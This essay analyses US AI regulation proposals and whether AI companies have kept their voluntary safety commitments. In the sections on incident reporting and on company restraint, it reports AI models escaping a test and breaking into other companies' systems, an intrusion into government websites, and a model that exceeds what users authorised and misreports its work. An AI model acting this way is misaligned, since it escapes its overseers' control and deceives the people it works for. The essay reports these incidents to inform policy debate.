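To check the report on Heron, a regulator would need not only documents but also access to the model itself, including the version without refusals, and enough computing power to repeat the main tests. It would also need remedies it could realistically use. Small fines would change little, and a regulator might never order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and banks rely on because of the disruption. Between these extremes, Congress could allow orders to fix a specific weakness, limits on who may use a dangerous ability, and personal liability for executives who sign false reports. The letter asks for enforcement power but doesn't specify which of these tools a regulator should have.

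Inspectors would create a security risk if they kept a copy of the dangerous version of Heron elsewhere, because somebody could steal it. This is a good reason for them to work on the developer's premises, but not for leaving them out, since they would see little that the company's own test staff had not already seen.

After the pre-release evaluation, the developer would have to report incidents. If Heron broke out of a customer's system two months after release and copied files from another company, the developer would have to tell the government within a set time, in a standard form, so that officials could warn others and compare the case with earlier ones. In the ARI letter, the coalition complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, which suggests that the duty should cover internal tests too.

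Defining an incident is hard. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. An AI law would need a definition narrow enough to avoid a flood of minor reports, such as chatbots swearing at customers, but broad enough to include the odd behaviour that could precede a disaster. The law would also have to specify when the reporting period begins. Starting it only once a company is certain of what happened would give companies a reason to investigate slowly. In July, OpenAI took a week to identify the agent as its own.

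Companies may also report less if every report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. Congress could punish concealing an incident more heavily than the incident, and keep technical details confidential until developers had fixed the weakness. It could also begin with a short list of events that are easy to recognise, such as unauthorised entry into somebody else's computers or the theft of a model's parameters, and let the regulator add to it. The rule would be less complete, but companies could start following it long before anyone agreed on a complete definition of a reportable incident.

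### One body for AI policy

Gates wants a single body inside the executive branch with the authority, staff and money to coordinate AI policy. Responsibility is now divided among agencies for national security, health, education, labour and energy, according to El Litoral's *Bill Gates presentó siete medidas para regular la inteligencia artificial*. The developer of Heron might have to deal with several of them, and each could assume that another was watching the biological risk. The new body would direct the agencies and develop independent standards for evaluating models. It is less clear whether it would also enforce step 5 or only coordinate the agencies that do.

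A body in the executive branch would answer to the president and so would struggle to enforce rules the president dislikes. Another president might use model reviews to punish companies that had offended the White House. An independent commission, whose members a president cannot easily dismiss, would offer more protection, but it would take longer to set up and have less influence over the Pentagon or the health department.

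Congress could reduce the danger by writing the criteria and deadlines into the statute and making officials give reasons for their decisions. Earlier in the year, the administration showed why this matters when it imposed export controls on frontier AI and then lifted them in full on 30 June. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published on 4 August, senators accepted that the security concerns might be real but warned that even justified interventions can do harm if the standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They concluded that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models needs a statute, according to the text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Without Gates's central body, the government may still intervene, but suddenly and under powers that Congress meant for something else.

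### Children and AI companions

Step 6 concerns AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Gates wants federal standards that require reliable age checks and ban designs intended to replace a child's human relationships. Heron could be harmless by the standards of step 5 and still fall under this rule once a company built a companion on it. The duty would therefore have to rest on whoever designs and runs the product as well as on the model's maker.

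The word "intended" would make the law hard to enforce, because a company will seldom write down that it means to replace a child's friends and can say that it only wanted an engaging product. A law that banned particular features would be easier to enforce. For instance, it could forbid companions from pleading with a child not to leave or discouraging the child from confiding in parents. Designers would find ways around any list of banned features, so a regulator would need the power to update it. Congress would also have to choose an age limit and decide whether a homework assistant that chats warmly counts as a companion.

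To find out which users are children, a platform has to check adults' ages too, and many people will not want to show a passport or their face to a chatbot company with which they discuss their troubles. Gates writes in the letter that people adopt technology when they trust it to keep personal information private. A separate service could confirm that a user is over the age limit without passing on a name or date of birth, which would answer much of this objection. Some teenagers would still borrow an older person's login.

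Without such a law, courts make the rules one company at a time. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August to a multibillion-dollar settlement of child safety allegations, with daily time limits for teenagers and a ban on overnight use. Those terms may be good, but they came after the alleged harm and bind only Meta. The law Gates wants would set a minimum standard for every company without waiting for a lawsuit.

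## Is it true that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough"?

The claim is not literally true. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has argued that AI companies should handle safety internally, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Two weeks before Gates's interview, Jacob Coxon told the same NBC programme that he would let the companies regulate themselves.

Gates was speaking loosely, though. A more useful test is whether the people who build frontier models still defend self-regulation as adequate, and few do so in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. Vice President JD Vance made much the same observation, which TechRadar quoted in its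 headline, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

The five company heads' calls for slower development in September support Gates's claim only indirectly, because someone can want a slower pace without wanting a law. The five differ much more on legislation than on speed.

### What the company heads want from Congress

Amodei has published the most detail, and his demands have grown. Anthropic first supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency and regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover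 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the results were bad enough.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and outlined five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
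- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one.
- A company meets mandatory safety thresholds before it makes its models more capable.

This is considerably more than Gates asked of Congress four days later, since his letter contains no speed limit.

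Amodei also wants to limit **pre-emption**, the overriding of state law by federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. His position on the states has shifted since June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative framework, let states regulate subjects such as child safety and consumer protection only where these fell outside the federal law's safety functions.

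Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, liked the November essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. By his count it had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have pre-empted some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock probably goes too far in saying that Anthropic's whole record fits a company avoiding oversight, since it helped pass the state laws. But those laws mostly require disclosure, and the October draft is hard to reconcile with the essay. He also proposed writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which is a fair test.

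Sam Altman's position is less exact. The Free Press Journal summarises it as a call for international standards on risk assessments, safeguards and human oversight. OpenAI was more specific about American law in a legislative framework it published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework set out pre-emption, which would override state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions for assessing models. By September OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July that would require the largest developers to submit to outside assessment. OpenAI therefore accepts that a law should bind it.

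Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay but thought the details needed work. Those details include how far governments should compel companies, so his endorsement doesn't show that he supports the legislation Gates wants. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has criticised the race among AI companies and said safety should come first. Companies can do that without a new law, so he is at most a probable supporter of one.

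Zuckerberg would be the clearest counterexample to Gates's claim, since Meta builds models that the law would probably cover. But the evidence that he thinks self-regulation is enough is weak, because the Free Press Journal says only that he "reportedly" does and doesn't quote him.

### Speaker Johnson and the White House accord

Mike Johnson mattered more than any of the company heads because, as Speaker, he largely controlled what the House voted on. On "Meet the Press" on 13 September, he called AI a "very important issue" but "not one that we can rush into", according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. He wanted some guardrails and also wanted to keep America's lead over China. He pointed out that the company heads asking for a slower pace had not explained how to achieve one, and said he would summon them all to one meeting.

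The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that Johnson preferred to trust the companies. This paraphrase goes further than his quoted words, but what he did next fits it fairly well. At the White House meeting on 29 September, two days after NBC broadcast Gates's interview, the company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the transcript released by his office, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson described its commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry". They include internal controls and several layers of internal and external review. He added that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

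A House task force that Johnson set up in February 2024 spent almost a year on principles and possible legislation, and a Senate group produced a 31-page statement that May. Johnson's argument for waiting is that technical progress has already made much of this work obsolete. That is a real problem for a statute that names particular tests or model sizes, but a weak reason to have no statute. Congress can tell an agency to keep the technical details up to date, as it does for aircraft, and a voluntary accord will go out of date just as quickly.

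Some Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, favoured a "much bigger role" for it in an interview on the day of Johnson's NBC appearance, though he did not ask for a moratorium (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Asked about Johnson's warning against hasty action, he replied that inaction was "kind of all they do" in Congress.

President Trump opposes the legislation Gates wants, but he is not quite defending self-regulation. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he thinks the government already has enough authority over AI companies. On this view, the White House would intervene when it saw fit, so companies would not be wholly policing themselves but would answer to one person's judgement, without rules they could read in advance.

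Even opponents of heavy regulation often want some legislation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) urged Congress in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* to pass light-touch rules that address the core concerns and could survive a presidential veto. People who want no new law at all seem to be a small group, but it includes the president, who can veto a bill.

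### What Coxon meant

24 Chasa also reports that Coxon wants AI companies to regulate themselves. The translation is accurate, though the position is surprising from someone who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Mint quotes him in English as saying he would "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves", because he thought the people running them were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down.

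The Bulgarian version leaves out the word "insist", which implies outside pressure, and it also leaves out the time frame. Mint understood Coxon to mean that the companies would regulate themselves while Congress worked on a long-term framework. Coxon also said that national regulation would have to adapt to each new model, so he evidently expected some. The word "allow" may refer to the antitrust problem, though he did not say so.

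The timing helps explain his trust. Amodei and Altman had called for slower progress the day before, and on the day of the NBC interview Coxon also told ABC that Amodei's essay was "a substantial step" towards a slowdown between the companies, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

Coxon is therefore a counterexample to Gates's claim only for the short term. Coxon's case for trusting the companies even that long is weak because it rests on the sincerity of the people in charge. He had explained in his own resignation posts why sincere people race anyway, and a public statement by two chief executives does not remove the incentive to race.

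### What voters say

The American public is closer to Gates than the outgoing Congress was. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure is almost 80% among Republicans, so the party's voters disagree with its president. Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, by his colleague Rodriguez (2026), also gives the proportion who think AI is advancing too quickly as two thirds, and says the view extends across the political spectrum.

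Wiblin does not name the pollsters or quote the questions, and answers to questions like these depend heavily on the wording. The phrase "even if it slows down development" makes the 80% more impressive, since people who support a rule in the abstract often change their minds once they hear of a downside. The word "keep" makes it less impressive, because it suggests that safety rules already exist and that somebody wants to remove them, which makes agreement the cautious choice. No federal statute of the kind Gates wants existed. "Safety" is also an easy word to support. Fewer people would probably support letting a new federal agency stop an American company from releasing a product, and fewer still if the question mentioned China.

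The question about speed does not test Gates's claim, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still trust the companies to slow down, as Coxon did, or distrust the government even more than the companies.

The 80% figure also leaves out a fifth of adults, more than 50 million people, though some of them presumably had no opinion. The support may be shallower than it looks. Wiblin himself ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash in November. A legislator could conclude from the same figures that most people want safety rules but few will vote against a candidate who fails to deliver them.

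### Would the rules protect the big companies?

If large AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their smaller rivals, their support is weak evidence about whether self-regulation works. David Sacks accused them of this motive in September, and Trump hinted at it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes the president asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question implies that these leaders expect to benefit from it.

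Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, so it burdens small companies more. Suppose that audits, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would have to close or sell itself to a larger company. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, supports national rules but warns of delays if licensed assessors are scarce. It compares the shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A small company could run out of money while it waited.

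The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address most of this concern. As introduced in July, the bill would require only "very large developers" to hire licensed organisations for continuing assessment. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Developers in the tier below would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. No small startup comes close to the top tier. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, check every year whether there were enough assessors, though this would only identify a shortage, not fix it.

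The heaviest duties would apply only to companies that meet both of these generous thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $15 billion of its investors' money but had little revenue would avoid them, however capable its model was. A threshold based on money will not both protect small competitors and cover every dangerous model.

Thresholds don't address pre-emption, where the suspicion of capture is better founded. A large developer gains if Congress replaces strict state laws with a weak federal one, even if its small rivals have no compliance costs. OpenAI's June framework and the October draft that Anthropic supported both fit this pattern. A weak law could also give companies a useful seal of approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raised this objection to Amodei's November proposals. They think nobody yet knows how to determine reliably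 what dangers a model might pose, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

A federal law would suit the company heads, which may be why they say that self-regulation is insufficient. This makes their statements weaker evidence for Gates's claim, but it gives no reason to think that self-regulation is sufficient. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, concludes that it is not. He does not want to rely on auditors paid by the companies and calls for a powerful federal agency.

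### Gates as a messenger

Gates has interests of his own. In his August interview with The New York Times, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he presented himself as an insider no longer driven by the profit incentives of running a company. That is true, but it doesn't mean he has no financial interest. His fortune came from Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

It is hard to say which way this would bias him. Strict rules would cost Microsoft money, but his proposed ban on models with removable safeguards would handicap the open-weight competitors of companies that sell closed models, including OpenAI. The ban could reduce competition, and recommending it is more awkward for him because a court found in 2000 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly. His past meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein have also hurt his reputation, although, as Știrile ProTV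 notes, he is not accused of involvement in Epstein's crimes.

These are reasons to be careful about taking Gates's word, but most of his case does not depend on it. Anyone can look up what Amodei, Johnson and Coxon said about self-regulation. Gates's credibility matters more when he reports what only he has heard, such as the private worries of people in the industry, because outsiders cannot check it. Coxon, who has a different background and worked at two of the companies, gives a similar account. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear privately.

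Gates can also be right about the problem but wrong about the solution. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made this argument about the August essay in the ABC News report *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026). Etzioni was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which was funded by Gates's Microsoft co-founder, Paul Allen. He thought a tax on robots that replace workers made sense, but compared the proposed token tax to "taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it measures effort rather than the displacement of workers. This is a good objection, because a nurse who uses a chatbot all day to write up her notes would generate a large tax bill without losing her job, while a short automated process could replace a clerk and incur almost no tax. Etzioni also worried that a tax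 on American tokens would send customers to Chinese models.

His other complaint was that Gates wanted to slow AI down until new policies and global agencies existed, while also writing that "We do not have the luxury of moving slowly." These positions conflict less if Gates meant that governments should hurry. Gates wrote in the same essay that he would probably support a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide but did not expect one.

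Etzioni and Gates both want government to make the rules, but they disagree about which officials should do it. Etzioni sees no need for new US agencies and wants the existing ones to adopt the right policies. He did not propose leaving the rules to the companies, and he warned that in three years it might be too late to act.

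## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Gates claims that self-regulation is not enough. AI companies have a mixed record on the safety promises they have made to governments since July 2023. The largest developers have done a good deal that no law required, but four of them have weakened their most important promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

### What the companies promised

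Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses and dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard the parameters of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study social risks such as bias, and apply AI to large problems such as climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies meant to follow these commitments only until regulation covered the same issues, which federal regulation still does not.

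The promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed them. Each company promised to decide in advance which risks it considered intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, it would not develop or release the model.

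Signatories also promised to publish a **safety framework**, a document in which a company says which dangers it will test for and how it will respond. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. The promises are conditional. If a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

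Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no framework by November 2025, a year and a half after the commitments were made. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which also signed but are not among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues found.

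The voluntary scheme that dumbfounded Gates in August came later, under an order that Trump signed in June 2026. Companies may choose to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the details. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the scheme as a test of hacking ability, which would leave out the biological threat that worries Gates most. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. Because the document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026),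 outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

Older arrangements had produced more. The federal testing office, CAISI, had run dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first made with the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar tests in May 2026, and those tests do cover biological and chemical risks, according to Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models*.

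### Three sets of marks

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether companies keep their promises. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. They then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described.

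The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where most scored zero. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, because it gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Both averages are low, but published evidence is least informative for this commitment, because a company that described its defences in detail would be helping thieves.

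Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and still score badly. The 53% figure therefore does not mean that companies broke about half their promises. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images partly because those that make no such models got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The promises were also vague. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, compared with about half if they had guessed. The whole team then discussed the rest.

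Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI assessed how much the companies had promised by comparing twelve safety frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" pausing, a commitment that is nearly impossible to violate. Seven of the twelve got no credit for internal audits. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would still have scored 54%, three times the median. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, and they publish their reasoning for every score.

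The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside evaluators finished testing a model only after staff had been using it widely for some time.

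These grades reflect the reviewers' values more than the other two studies' findings do. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine did. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users add the controls they need. That objection is reasonable for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

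The results for five companies show how much depends on the question:

| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | Did not sign |
| Strength of the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Overall safety practice (Future of Life Institute) | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

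Anthropic's 80% and 34% are compatible, because a company can keep a weak promise perfectly.

All three studies rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves. Those publications are good evidence of what a safety framework says and how its wording has changed, and of whether one exists at all, but poor evidence of how carefully staff ran a test or whether an executive overruled them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Its July edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The ranking may still have been fair, because the other companies may have been worse, but readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI's containment was inadequate.

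Such studies also cannot show what effect the promises had. All 16 companies in the White House study publish what their models can do, but they would surely have done so anyway, because it helps sell the models.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The best example of a promise that did change a company's behaviour is Anthropic's policy before February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) says this rule pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter protections in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable.

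On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

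Anthropic gave other reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest security standards, which a report by the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the federal government had not.

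The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It does not commit Anthropic to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous.

Anthropic did not literally break the old promise. It says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went on, and it had always described the policy as one it would revise. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it before having to act on it. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale in May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter protections. It changed the security standard so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders, arguing that thefts by such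 insiders made little difference to the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but Anthropic was deciding what its own obligations should be. By the end of May 2026 it had issued three further versions of the new policy, according to its own list.

Some of the changes make Anthropic easier to check. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. It also promises to commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. However, many of its plans for improving safeguards are now public goals rather than firm commitments.

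Anthropic has been more open about its retreat than its competitors have been about theirs. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. If every company makes its promises conditional in this way, one careless developer can release all the others from theirs.

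### Missing reports and cancelled launches

Companies have also released models without doing what their current frameworks appeared to require. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published the month after the release, no longer contained them.

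OpenAI's disputes are about what its promises mean. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classified as highly capable at cyberattacks. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification should have triggered extra safeguards in case the model acted against its instructions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". OpenAI may have read its rule correctly, but it both wrote and interpreted the rule, and nobody else could overrule it.

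A second dispute began in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major models since then. OpenAI had evaluated the models under an older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. The omission is awkward for OpenAI after the July incident. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied. Its commitment is no longer purely voluntary, because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the Midas Project is right, the legal duty was not enough to make OpenAI produce the assessments on time.

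The Midas Project also says it has found that companies consistently set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. A group that collects violations will naturally find many, and it has less reason to count the times a company held back a release.

AI companies have kept voluntary safety commitments in several cases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to selected partners at first, so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before wider release. No law required this, and it meant turning away customers. In August OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and paused some internal work on it until security improved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early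 September and voluntarily published an evaluation that placed it in the highest risk category for cyberattacks.

On 28 September, the day after NBC broadcast the Gates interview, OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reported that OpenAI would continue training only after it had strengthened the containment of its tests and set up live monitoring.

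This is real restraint, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure. It had just apologised for a June intrusion into Australian government websites, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without outside safety standards, and its president was about to meet Trump. Customers would also notice the faults. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for restraint as well as a safety one. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is better evidence for self-regulation, because it mostly protected people other than the model's would-be buyers.

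### The incentive to release early

The prisoner's dilemma, a simple scenario from game theory, explains why companies that want to be careful may still hurry. Suppose two developers each have a new AI model that they can test fully or release early. If both test, each earns 3 units of profit. If only one releases early, it wins most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both release early, neither gains an advantage and the public trusts both less, so each earns 2.

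| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A releases early** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If company B tests, company A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 2 by releasing early too and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. A promise to test doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking it.

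Suppose a law imposes a fine F for early release, and the regulator detects early release with probability q. The expected fine is then qF. If B tests, A can expect 4 − qF from releasing early and 3 from testing. If B releases early, A can expect 2 − qF from releasing early and 1 from testing. In both cases, testing is better for A once qF is greater than 1.

A fine of 4 with a one-in-five chance of detection costs only 0.8 on average, so both companies still release early. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection would raise the average cost to 1.6 and change their decision. The fine also has to be scaled to the company. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation. If one unit in the table stood for $50 million, the maximum fine would be only 0.02 units, and the companies would release early even if they were certain to be caught.

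The model leaves out several reasons why developers sometimes hold back. A company that releases a dangerous model may lose its reputation and its customers, which could reduce the 4 to below 3 and remove the temptation. Liability works like a fine that a court sets afterwards. It deters less when victims cannot prove which model a criminal used, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

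The two developers also face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each keeps testing until the other releases a model early, and then releases early in every later round. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 less in every round after it. If each company values each round at least half as much as the one before, neither gains overall by cheating, and both can keep testing without any law. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards is a version of this strategy.

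But cooperation works only if each company can see whether the other has really tested, which is hard when so much of the evidence is private. Both companies must also expect to face the same choice many more times. A developer that believes the first company to build superintelligence will win permanently has little reason to worry about what its rival does next time. Additional developers make cooperation even harder, since any of them can start the race. The Future of Life Institute notes that when AI companies endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, none offered to go first.

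The table also includes only the companies' profits. It leaves out harm to the public, such as a pandemic resulting from an early release, so even the agreement that is best for both developers might require too little testing to protect everyone else.

Regulators can also fine companies by mistake. If a company that tested properly still has a probability r of being fined, testing is the better choice only when (q − r) × F is greater than 1. A regulator that cannot tell good testing from bad would fine both kinds of company equally often, so no fine, however large, would encourage testing. Anthropic's trouble interpreting its own biological tests suggests that the law Gates wants could face this problem.

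## How has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

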